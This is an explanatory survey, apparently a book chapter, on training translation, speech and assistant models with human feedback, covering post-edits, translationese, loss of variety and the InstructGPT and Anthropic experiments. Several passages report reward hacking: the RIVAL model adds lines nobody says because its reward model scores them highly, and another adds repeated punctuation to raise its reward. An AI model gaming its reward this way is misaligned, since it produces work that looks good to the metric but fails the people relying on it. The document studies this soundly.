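A reward model can also become less reliable as the translation model changes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *RIVAL*, which used subtitles from the Chinese video site Bilibili. They had no professional translations of the subtitles, so they treated GPT-4o's translations as better than those of a small Qwen model. The reward model learned to tell the two apart with 99.5% accuracy. They then used it to train the Qwen model with GRPO.

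The reward rose steadily, but the final translations were worse than those from plain fine-tuning on GPT-4o's versions. The model had started adding lines that nobody says in the video, and the reward model gave these additions high scores. The reward model's only examples of bad translations came from the original Qwen model, which made different mistakes. Its near-perfect accuracy may also have come partly from differences between the good and bad examples that were unrelated to quality.

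Li and colleagues fixed this by training the two models in turn. After each round, they retrained the reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the Qwen model's latest ones and some from earlier rounds. GPT-4o scored the results on a scale where its own translations averaged 4.00. Plain fine-tuning got 3.46, and the first round of reinforcement learning got 3.26. After they updated the reward model, the next round got 3.68 and the one after that got 3.53.

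The accuracy rating followed the same pattern, rising from 2.69 to 3.28 and then falling to 3.06. Updating the reward model helped, but it didn't make training stable. In a separate experiment on WMT texts, Li and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict BLEU scores, which kept the wording closer to the references and made progress steadier.

This is weaker evidence about human feedback than it might seem, because GPT-4o supplied the preferred translations and was also the main judge. A model that learned to write like GPT-4o could score well for that reason alone. The later rounds also scored higher than fine-tuning on CometKiwi, a more independent check, but only slightly.

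### Corrections as preferences

A post-edit is a machine translation that a translator has corrected. Developers can compare it with the original translation and treat the corrected version as the better one. The two versions usually share most of their words, so the differences show fairly precisely what was wrong.

The translation company Unbabel trained its Tower+ models partly on feedback from professional linguists, who corrected an earlier Tower model's output and chose between different translations (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, *TOWER+*, 2025). Unbabel mixed this feedback with pairs that automatic metrics had ranked. DPO gave little or no improvement in translation over the fine-tuned model. Weighted preference optimisation, a variant that counts a pair more heavily if the current model is likely to write such answers itself, worked better. Because the training data combined people's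 judgments with automatic ones, we can't tell from the overall result how much the linguists' work contributed.

Post-edits also go out of date. Translators correct the output of a company's current system, which the company later replaces with a better one. The new system's translations of most sentences may be better than the corrected old ones. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Amazon, where collecting new corrections for every model would cost too much.

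In a set of about 24,000 English-to-Hindi post-edits, translators tended to keep the old system's wording. 55% of the post-edits were closer to the old system's output, and 24% were closer to the new model's. The post-edits were still useful because they followed Amazon's style guide in ways that the new model did not.

Suppose an old system translated the rain sentence as "It is raining ropes", and a translator changed this to "It's raining strongly", using a contraction to follow the style guide. The new model writes "It is raining heavily". The translator's version is better because it uses the contraction, but worse because "strongly" is not the usual word. Ideally, the new model would learn to write "It's raining heavily".

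DPO isn't designed for this. It widens the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions, and it may do so by making "It's raining strongly" more probable. StalePO uses a different loss:

loss = σ(r(corrected)) − σ(r(corrected) − r(uncorrected))

As in DPO, r is β times the logarithm of the factor by which a translation's probability has changed. (This leaves out a term that limits changes at each token.) Suppose r is 1 for the corrected version and −1 for the uncorrected one. The DPO loss is then 0.13 and the StalePO loss is −0.15. If the two values are −1 and −3 instead, the gap and the DPO loss stay the same, but the StalePO loss falls to −0.61. Training with StalePO therefore tends to make both old translations less probable, especially the uncorrected one.

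Lowering both probabilities could damage the model, so Dhaipule and colleagues added a penalty that applies whenever the model's original translation becomes less probable. This steers the model away from the old system's faults without making it copy the translator's whole sentence.

### Better style, lower accuracy

Dhaipule and colleagues tested the method on a 120-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each translated segment for seven things, including style, fluency, accuracy and correct terminology, and human translators repeated the checks on 2,000 segments. The results for English to Hindi are changes from the original model in the percentage of segments that passed:

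| Method | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on post-edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| StalePO without the token-level limit | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
| StalePO, human raters | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |

DPO gave no overall gain. StalePO raised the share of segments that passed every check by 14.9 percentage points according to the AI judge and 13.8 according to the human raters. The judge and the raters agree on the direction of the changes in style, fluency and accuracy, although the raters saw a much larger improvement in fluency. Amazon doesn't publish the original pass rates, so we can't tell how good the translations were to begin with.

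Comparing the translations with the post-edits would have reversed the ranking. Fine-tuning raised BLEU by 8.4 points because it taught the model to copy the translators' wording, while StalePO lowered BLEU by about one point.

Accuracy fell partly because of what the feedback contained. For Hindi, the researchers had kept only post-edits that made the language more conversational or fixed the punctuation. The style guide often prefers an English word in Hindi script to a formal Hindi one, for example एंटर for "enter" instead of दर्ज. According to Dhaipule and colleagues, the model learned to simplify, but it also simplified where it shouldn't have. The human raters traced most of the decline to small pieces of text left untranslated, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. Training the model to borrow more English words probably led it to sometimes leave the English as it was.

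This is less serious than changing the meaning. A Hindi speaker who knows some English may still understand the sentence, but one who doesn't will miss part of it. The same habit can therefore make a translation more natural in one sentence and less accurate in another.

The two qualities can also improve together. Plain fine-tuning on the same Hindi post-edits improved both fluency and accuracy, though it did little for style. For English to Turkish, the researchers used 10,000 post-edits without filtering them by topic. StalePO raised style by 2.3 points, fluency by 1.3, accuracy by 1.0, and the share of segments that passed every check by 4.6. It is plausible that the broader set of corrections protected accuracy, but we can't be sure, because human raters didn't check the Turkish results and the original model was already stronger in Turkish. A company that cares about accuracy would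 still do well to include corrections of meaning in its training data.

Once a new model translates better than the old post-edits in every respect, StalePO can no longer use them to improve it. Further improvement then requires people to correct the new model's own mistakes.

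## Can feedback teach a model to sound natural?

StalePO made Amazon's Hindi translations more fluent, but people usually mean more than fluency when they call a text natural. A text can be free of mistakes and still sound as if it was translated or written by a chatbot.

Feedback can make individual texts and recordings sound more natural. The evidence for this is limited, because many experiments on naturalness use programs instead of human raters, and because training on better examples sometimes works just as well. Feedback can also make a model's outputs more alike, which people can't notice from a single output.

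### How researchers measure naturalness

The most direct method is to ask people to choose the more natural of two texts, rank several, or mark the phrases that sound wrong. For speech, listeners traditionally rate each recording from 1 to 5, and researchers report the average as a mean opinion score. In several recent studies, listeners choose between two recordings instead.

Programs are cheaper, but they measure narrower things. Some measure how varied the vocabulary is. The type-token ratio divides the number of distinct words by the total, so "It is raining and raining" scores 4/5, or 0.8. Long texts repeat more words and score lower, so researchers also use MTLD, the average number of words it takes for the ratio to drop to a set level, such as 0.72. Other programs are classifiers that learn to tell translations from texts originally written in the language, or machine translations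 from human ones. Others calculate perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, because unnatural phrases tend to be harder to predict.

These measures can conflict. A writer who always picks the most common word will produce text with low perplexity, which counts as natural, but also low variety, which counts as unnatural.

### Better examples can reduce translationese

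*Lost in Literalism*, by Li and colleagues, attributes translationese to fine-tuning. Three expert translators marked overly literal passages in translations by several models. The study counted a document as seriously affected if such passages made up more than 20% of it, as they did in 43% of GPT-4's English-to-Chinese translations and 50% of its German-to-English ones.

Asking GPT-4 for a more natural style helped in Chinese but not in English, where the share rose to 53%. Having it translate first and then polish its own translation worked better, reducing the shares to 25% and 42%. GPT-4 could evidently write more natural sentences than it did when asked to translate. (The study did not include reasoning models, which may do better.)

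To check whether fine-tuning was the cause, the translators also examined 500 examples from a fine-tuning dataset. More than a fifth of the text was overly literal in 40% of the English-to-Chinese examples and 34% of the German-to-English ones.

Li and colleagues then had GPT-4 polish the reference translations in about 31,600 training examples, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the result. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on new translations by GPT-4. The translators ranked the three versions, with 1 as the best:

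| Fine-tuned on | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original references | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| References polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The control shows that most of the gain came from the polishing, not just from using a stronger model to write the examples. Quality estimation scores also rose slightly, so the more natural wording doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. One German sentence uses the verb *aufwarten* to say that some guitar amplifiers offer impressive authenticity. The model trained on the original references wrote that they "wait with an authenticity", because *warten* on its own means "wait". After training on polished references, it wrote "deliver a level of authenticity". Here the literal translation was inaccurate as well as unnatural, and the new wording fixed both problems.

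Discarding bad examples also helped. Removing the 20% with the highest perplexity improved both naturalness and estimated quality. Naturalness kept improving up to about 40%, but removing much more than that made both worse.

None of this required reinforcement learning or new human ratings for training, although GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback. When bad examples cause unnatural wording, fixing the examples may be the simplest remedy.

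### Rewarding naturalness and meaning together

Rewarding a translation model only for natural wording can produce fluent sentences that no longer match the source text. Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, therefore rewarded both natural wording and faithfulness to the source. They trained a small model on 495 English books and their published Dutch translations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning and tested it on 31 other books.

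Each translation received two scores. A classifier estimated the probability that a human had translated it, and COMET scored how well it matched the source and the reference. The reward was the harmonic mean of the two:

reward = 2 / (1/naturalness + 1/content)

If the naturalness score was below 0.5 or the content score below 0.85, the reward was zero, so the model could not make up for lost meaning by sounding better. A translation that scored 0.6 for naturalness and 0.9 for content would earn 0.72. One that scored 0.95 and 0.8 would earn nothing, although its plain average is higher. The researchers also kept training the model to imitate the published translations, which stopped it from changing too much.

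| System | Estimated errors (MetricX, lower is better) | Share classified as human | Variety (MTLD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published human translation | – | 69.3% | 96.0 |
| Starting model | 2.66 | 18.9% | 90.4 |
| Content reward only | 2.64 | 19.1% | 90.9 |
| Naturalness reward only | 2.67 | 24.7% | 91.2 |
| Both rewards | 2.63 | 33.4% | 93.3 |
| Both rewards, without imitation | 3.06 | 52.2% | 92.4 |

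With both rewards, variety rose about halfway to the level of the human translations, and accuracy did not fall. Surprisingly, the translations were also more natural with both rewards than with the naturalness reward alone. Lai and colleagues don't have a firm explanation for this.

The last row shows why the imitation was necessary. Without it, the classifier labeled over half of the translations as human, but the estimated errors increased and the vocabulary became slightly less varied. Even in the main experiment, the researchers had to delete repeated punctuation marks, which the model had started adding because they raised its reward.

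A rival method trained a model on original Dutch texts with a special label. The model used a more varied vocabulary than the human translators, with an MTLD of 96.8, but its estimated errors rose to 3.05. It translated "community hikes" as *gemeenschapsfietsen*, or "community bicycles", and gave a common word an old-fashioned spelling learned from older Dutch books. The model with both rewards wrote *gemeenschapshikes*, which keeps the meaning but copies the English almost piece by piece. The human translator wrote *groepsuitstapjes*, roughly "group outings".

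That example suggests that the scores miss a lot. Lai and colleagues did not run a large human evaluation, and the classifier that measured naturalness had also supplied the reward. The rise in variety is more independent evidence, but vocabulary is only part of style. The experiment shows that developers can balance two automatic rewards, but not whether Dutch readers would enjoy the books more.

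### An English accent

A model's writing can sound translated even when nobody asked for a translation. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) asked models to describe the subjects of 3,722 Wikipedia entries in English, Chinese and French, and compared the results with what native speakers had written.

They compared large collections of text, because unnatural habits may not show in a single one. To compare vocabulary, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of people (P) and of the model (Q):

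JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q

It is zero if both use every word equally often. A second measure compared sentence structures.

Llama 3.1's Chinese sentences were closer in structure to English than to native Chinese. English uses the passive voice far more than Chinese does. One passive pattern appeared 56 times per 40,000 word sequences in Llama's Chinese, compared with 10 times in native Chinese and 175 times in native English. Together, Llama's passive sentences sound foreign even if each one is grammatical.

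To correct this, Guo and colleagues took Chinese answers by native speakers and had a model translate them into English and back. They then used DPO to train models to prefer the originals. On question answering, the structural difference from native text fell from 12.2 to 9.4 for Llama 3.1 and from 12.3 to 11.2 for Qwen2 when each model was trained with its own back-translations. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test did not fall. But Llama's vocabulary hardly changed, and its sentence structure in essays barely improved unless Qwen2 had made the back-translations.

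These models are now old, and newer ones may have a weaker accent, but the trouble Guo and colleagues had with human raters is still relevant. When they tried to collect human judgments to check their measures, the annotators found it difficult to judge naturalness from individual texts. If people can't tell whether one answer sounds natural, choosing between two won't teach a model to sound natural. The native texts supplied information that ordinary comparisons probably would not have.

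### Listening to speech

Speech is a better test of human feedback, because listeners easily notice a flat or mechanical voice and no program measures this reliably. The hard part is prosody, the pattern of pitch, rhythm and pauses. *FlexSpeech* (2025), for instance, used DPO on a small set of hand-labelled pairs to correct unnatural pauses and mechanical timing.

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) compared automatic rewards with listeners' choices for Korean call-centre speech in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*. They started with a speech model trained on about 36,000 hours of Korean and fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one agent's voice. In one experiment, they trained it with GRPO, using a reward based mainly on how accurately a speech recognizer could transcribe its speech. In another, they collected 200 human choices between the model's recordings, used them to train the model with DPO,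 and repeated this twice with new recordings and choices.

To evaluate the systems, 27 people cast 596 votes on which of two recordings had more natural pitch and flow. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training | Transcription errors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO for accurate transcription | 2.20% | 754 |
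| GRPO with voice similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| Listeners' choices, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Listeners' choices, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Listeners' choices, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

GRPO made the speech easier to transcribe but nearly monotone. On the usual Elo scale, the ratings imply that listeners would prefer the starting model over the GRPO version about 91% of the time. With an added reward for sounding like the original speaker, the model often failed to stop talking.

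The evidence for training on listeners' choices is weaker than these failures suggest. Only round 2 beat the starting model, and its 40-point lead implies winning just 56% of comparisons. With 596 votes spread over nine systems, that could easily be chance. The starting model had already learned from 18 hours of suitable examples, which may have left little to improve. Shin and colleagues suggest that later rounds helped less because the recordings in each pair had become more alike. The experiment's clearest finding is that rewarding accuracy alone can ruin naturalness.

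Larger sets of listener judgments now exist. *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 99,000 pairs of recordings with human feedback on their naturalness. The published version (2026) reports that its reward model reached 77.2% accuracy on a test of such judgments, compared with 72.7% for a conventional Bradley–Terry reward model. It also reports that developers can use the new reward model to train speech models.

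Such reward models still have quirks. *M5-TTS* (2026) trained a judge on about 100,000 human choices and used it to compare the paper's speech model with a competitor's on 311 pairs of recordings. Swapping the order of the recordings changed 7.4% of the verdicts. The judge preferred M5-TTS overall in either order, but a model trained on its judgments would learn from some verdicts that depended only on which recording came first.

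### Everyone gets the same story

Even training on a perfect record of people's choices might not produce humanlike writing. If raters tend to prefer familiar wording, training will favour it every time, and the model will stop using the less common wording that people also use.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF reduces variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and measured how much the summaries of each post differed. After RLHF, they were much more alike in wording and meaning than after fine-tuning alone. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference.

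Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike, which suggests that the model was settling into a general style. Best-of-16 selection with the same reward model did not make the summaries more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain the change. The researchers found no clear change in the variety of responses to general instructions, but their measures were designed for shorter texts.

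Raising the KL penalty reduced both the quality of summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post. In theory, a higher penalty should have preserved more variety, so the theory must be missing something about how training works in practice.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a model several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Three of the stories open with "Without a goodbye, Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold", and in all three she leaves behind a man called Liam. A reader who saw only one of these stories would have little reason to complain.

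They trace this partly to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues represent this with a reward that has two main parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is how good the text really is, and α is how much raters favour text that the starting model finds probable. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives:

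π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Suppose "It is raining heavily" and "It's pouring" are equally good translations, and the starting model writes the first one four times as often as the second. Without the bias, RLHF would keep the ratio at 4 to 1 at any β. If α is 0.5, the ratio becomes 8 to 1 at β = 1 and 4,096 to 1 at β = 0.1, so a mild preference for familiar wording can almost eliminate an equally good alternative.

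To check that the bias is real, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a set of human ratings, where both answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but less clear evidence of a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and the typical one may be easier to understand. The estimates also use the average probability per token and the dataset's own rating scale, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula to predict how much variety a model will lose.

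Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at successive stages of training. On a scale with a maximum of 100%, variety fell from 45.4% for the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then by a smaller amount, to 10.8%, after DPO, which trains on preferences.

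This loss of variety comes with a recognizable style. The online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* calls it "ChatGPTese" and mentions models that would not write poetry without rhymes. Raters' other habits can add to this style. Lambert warns that a model can pick up raters' preference for certain formatting, and it can also pick up their preference for long answers.

The problem persists in newer models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models that should have chosen evenly between options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases, the model's scores favored one option by odds of over a million to one. The paper traces this to training after pretraining. The forum post *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a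 random weekday. It adds that recent models may vary their sentences and paragraphs more than older ones did.

### Getting some variety back

A simple remedy is verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers at once, such as five stories, and an estimate of how probable each one is. For the prompt "Without a goodbye", this produced stories about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing during a dance.

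On creative writing, the method raised an automatic measure of variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and an AI judge rated the quality of the poems about as high as before. People noticed the difference too. They rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
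| A list of texts | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, simply asking for a list achieved most of the gain. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

These requests work, which means that much of the variety is still in the model after training but ordinary requests don't bring it out. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with translationese, where GPT-4 wrote more naturally when asked to polish than when asked to translate.

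### When people prefer something less natural

When a single sentence has an obvious fault, readers usually prefer the more natural version. Few would choose "wait with an authenticity" over "deliver a level of authenticity", so their choices can teach a model to avoid phrases like the first.

Texts that each sound natural can be unnatural as a group. Guo and colleagues define a model as natural if a group of native speakers could have produced its texts as a set. If a model keeps writing stories about a character named Elara, each story could pass as one person's work, but a group of people would not all write about her. Raters who compare two stories at a time never see this repetition, and may have good reasons to choose the Elara story every time.

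Quality scores also diverge from naturalness when real people sound less polished than the model. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) reports that original human recordings had lower predicted quality than model-generated speech, although the recordings produced fewer transcription errors. A human recording is natural by definition, so a score that ranks it below synthetic speech must be measuring something other than naturalness, perhaps how clean the speech sounds. The paper also warns that preferring expert speech in training doesn't guarantee better results.

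A model that plays an ordinary person has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being urged to donate to charity, and compared the results with real conversations. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations were closer to the real ones, and the simulated people resisted more and changed their minds more often. Their language was still more complex than real people's.

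Votes can even depend on things that aren't in the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, notes that users may perceive a faster answer as more fluent or reliable. It adds that a liking for an answer's style is hard to separate from a genuine preference for the answer.

Whether the difference matters depends on the use. A company translating one instruction manual loses little if the model always chooses the most familiar phrase. A publisher generating hundreds of stories would need to have raters judge them as a set or to compare them with a large collection of human writing, because raters who only choose the better of two stories can't tell that all the others begin the same way.

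## How much did human feedback improve summaries and assistants?

Between 2020 and 2022, three experiments persuaded developers to train language models on human feedback. The first was on summaries of Reddit posts, and the other two were on assistants that answer all kinds of requests. In all three, people clearly preferred the models trained on feedback to the same models before that training.

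It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback itself. Some of it came from earlier stages of training, and a good prompt could sometimes achieve a lot without any training. Accuracy improved on some measures and declined on others. The models are weak by current standards, but the experiments are still useful because the researchers published results for several stages of training.

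### Summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users often add a short summary to their long posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 123,000 of these posts and fine-tuned OpenAI models to imitate the summaries. They then gathered 64,832 comparisons, in which hired raters usually chose between two summaries of the same post, and trained a reward model on them. Finally, they trained the summarizing model with PPO and a KL penalty.

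Raters compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. A feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate won 43%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these figures imply that the small model would beat the large one in about 67% of direct comparisons. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70% of the time against the posters.

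One post came from a 20-year-old who was nervous about a first date at the beach. The imitation model's summary began "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago". The feedback model's summary began "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", and also mentioned that he was nervous and excited. Both read well, but the second includes more of what he wrote.

The feedback model's summary is also longer, which was typical. The feedback models had learned to use more of the space allowed because raters liked fuller summaries. To measure the effect of length, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted raters' choices from which model wrote each summary and how the lengths compared. When they used it to adjust for equal lengths, the larger feedback model's win rate fell to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over an imitation model of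 the same size.

Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy (whether the summary agreed with the post), coverage (whether it included the important information) and coherence (whether it was easy to read on its own). The larger feedback model beat the imitation models on all three, with the biggest gain in coverage. Every model scored high on coherence, the closest of the three to naturalness. Raters gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the feedback model's summaries, compared with 20% of the imitation model's and 23% of those written by the posters.

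Feedback therefore improved accuracy here. The task made this fairly easy because the raters could check each summary against the post. Their instructions listed several qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance. Accuracy came third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear, and style came last.

In one difficult comparison, raters chose between two summaries of a woman's post about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. The first said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't quite said. The second said only that she feared crying and offending her future mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four raters chose the first and three the second, so a model trained on the majority choice would learn to accept a small inaccuracy in exchange for better coverage.

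The reward model detected some errors of meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. When people improved a summary with small edits, it scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and other people preferred that version 84% of the time. But when the edits made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 63% and 76%. The model had learned a stronger bias toward longer summaries than the raters had.

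The experiment doesn't show that giving feedback is a better use of people's time than writing examples. People spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, while the imitation models learned from summaries that Reddit users had posted for their own purposes. Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford a fair test, in which people would have spent a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries.

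### From Reddit to the news

The researchers also had the Reddit models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without any further training. Raters scored the results from 1 to 7. The models in this table all had 6.7 billion parameters:

| Summary | Average length in characters | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, shown example summaries | 142 | 4.60 |
| Model trained to imitate Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
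| Model trained on feedback about Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| Model trained to imitate news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Highlights published with the article | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The model trained to imitate Reddit users was slightly worse at summarizing news than a pretrained model given a few examples in its prompt. Human feedback then raised its score by 0.84 points. Length again explains some of this gain, since the summaries became 48 characters longer. An extra 100 characters went with a gain of 0.38 points before feedback and 0.87 after it, so length probably accounts for 0.2 to 0.4 points. The rest of the gain suggests that the model learned something about summarizing in general from raters' choices. It scored close to a model trained on news summaries, with summaries little more than half as long.

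The highlights that served as the human reference were a weak standard. Raters scored the first three sentences of the article higher, though only slightly higher after adjusting for length. In 20 of 143 cases the researchers examined, raters preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of these cases, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that matches a human reference may therefore still not be very good.

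ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, would not have shown the improvement on Reddit posts, because the feedback models scored slightly lower on it than the imitation models did. When comparing two summaries by the same model, raters preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time for imitation models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the larger feedback model.

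### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the approach used for summarizing also works for almost any request. To make InstructGPT, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by about 40 contractors, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of model outputs, and then used reinforcement learning. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the default model for customers using the company's programming interface. Part of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 was that it answered requests. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, such as "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," while InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures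 and sent them back.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the largest GPT-3. But GPT-3 did better with a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. Two of the researchers competed to find the best such prompt, and when GPT-3 was given the winning one, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT 71% of the time.

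The win rate that best shows the effect of feedback is 73%, against a model of the same size that had only imitated the contractors' answers. Even this comparison does not fully isolate that effect, because the researchers used the reward model to choose the best version of the imitation model, which therefore benefited a little from the rankings. Reinforcement learning also started from a different model, which had trained for less time on the contractors' answers and on some ordinary text as well.

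### Fewer inventions, or more?

The overall preference hides large differences between individual qualities. OpenAI published these figures, which combine models of three sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Answers with invented content on closed tasks | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Answers appropriate for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |

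In a closed task, such as summarizing a document, the answer should contain only information from the text supplied. InstructGPT invented content about half as often as GPT-3 (the paper gives its rate as 21%), which is the result people usually cite. The imitation model invented content even less often, so all of the improvement came from imitation, and the feedback stage reversed part of it.

The researchers don't explain this. One possibility is that the imitation model wrote shorter answers, which leave less room for made-up claims. When discussing a different test, the researchers suggest that its answers may have been very short or otherwise poor. If so, raters may have preferred fuller answers despite their extra errors, much as in the wedding-dress example.

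On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, however, feedback did more than imitation to increase the share of answers that were both true and informative. When a program scored the largest models, imitation had raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but the share that was both true and informative only from 25% to 27%. The model was mostly avoiding falsehoods by saying little of use. After feedback, 71% of answers were true and 69% were both true and informative.

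That gain depended on the prompt. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the share of true and informative answers was 24% for GPT-3, 21% for GPT-3 after imitation training and 32% for InstructGPT. In human evaluations, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Later research on truthfulness has also had mixed results.

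InstructGPT could still give fluent answers that were wrong. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that few training prompts had contained a false assumption. The model also gave no prediction of what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, answering that there were too many unpredictable factors. The researchers had told raters to reward humility, and they think the model learned to hedge as a result.

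### Losses on standard tests

Feedback training also made the model worse at some standard tests. The largest models got these scores without any examples in the prompt, and higher is better in every row:

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | With feedback | With feedback and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
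| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

In translation and in questions about a passage, reinforcement learning caused most of the decline. On DROP, most of the decline came from imitation rather than the feedback. The scores may also exaggerate the losses. BLEU penalizes freer wording, and the researchers cut off each answer at the first line break, which would lower the scores of a model that had started to begin its answers with an introduction.

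The last column shows the model the researchers call InstructGPT. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the losses in translation and in answering questions about a passage, helped little on DROP, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Raters liked the answers about as much as before.

Increasing the KL penalty instead, even to 100 times its usual size, didn't restore the scores in tests on the smallest model, and it sharply reduced the reward. The penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' requests, which may be why it protected other abilities less than training directly on varied text did.

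The losses probably mattered less to OpenAI's customers than the table suggests. Questions with definite answers and classification tasks made up only about 18% of their use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, but raters preferred InstructGPT to that model 78% of the time. Training for good test scores can neglect what people like in an answer, and vice versa.

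### Fresh feedback every week

OpenAI had collected most of its comparisons before reinforcement learning began. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested what happens when people keep judging the newest model. At the AI company Anthropic, they paid workers to chat with a 52-billion-parameter model. At each turn, the worker chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one.

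This project started with a model trained to behave as if its prompt always contained sample conversations with a good assistant, a technique called context distillation. The project had no stage in which the model imitated answers written by people, so the "initial state" was closer to GPT-3 with a good prompt than to OpenAI's imitation model.

The workers first made 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness using the starting model. They made another 52,000 using best-of-n selection, usually from 16 replies. Over about the next five weeks, the researchers retrained the reward model and the assistant roughly every week and gave the workers the new versions to judge, which produced 22,000 more comparisons.

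This was meant to make the reward model more reliable on the best replies. Each new assistant gave people better replies to compare, but they were harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of the workers' choices in the first set, 70% in the second and 67% in the weekly set. Because reinforcement learning makes a model's replies less varied, the researchers used several versions of the assistant at once.

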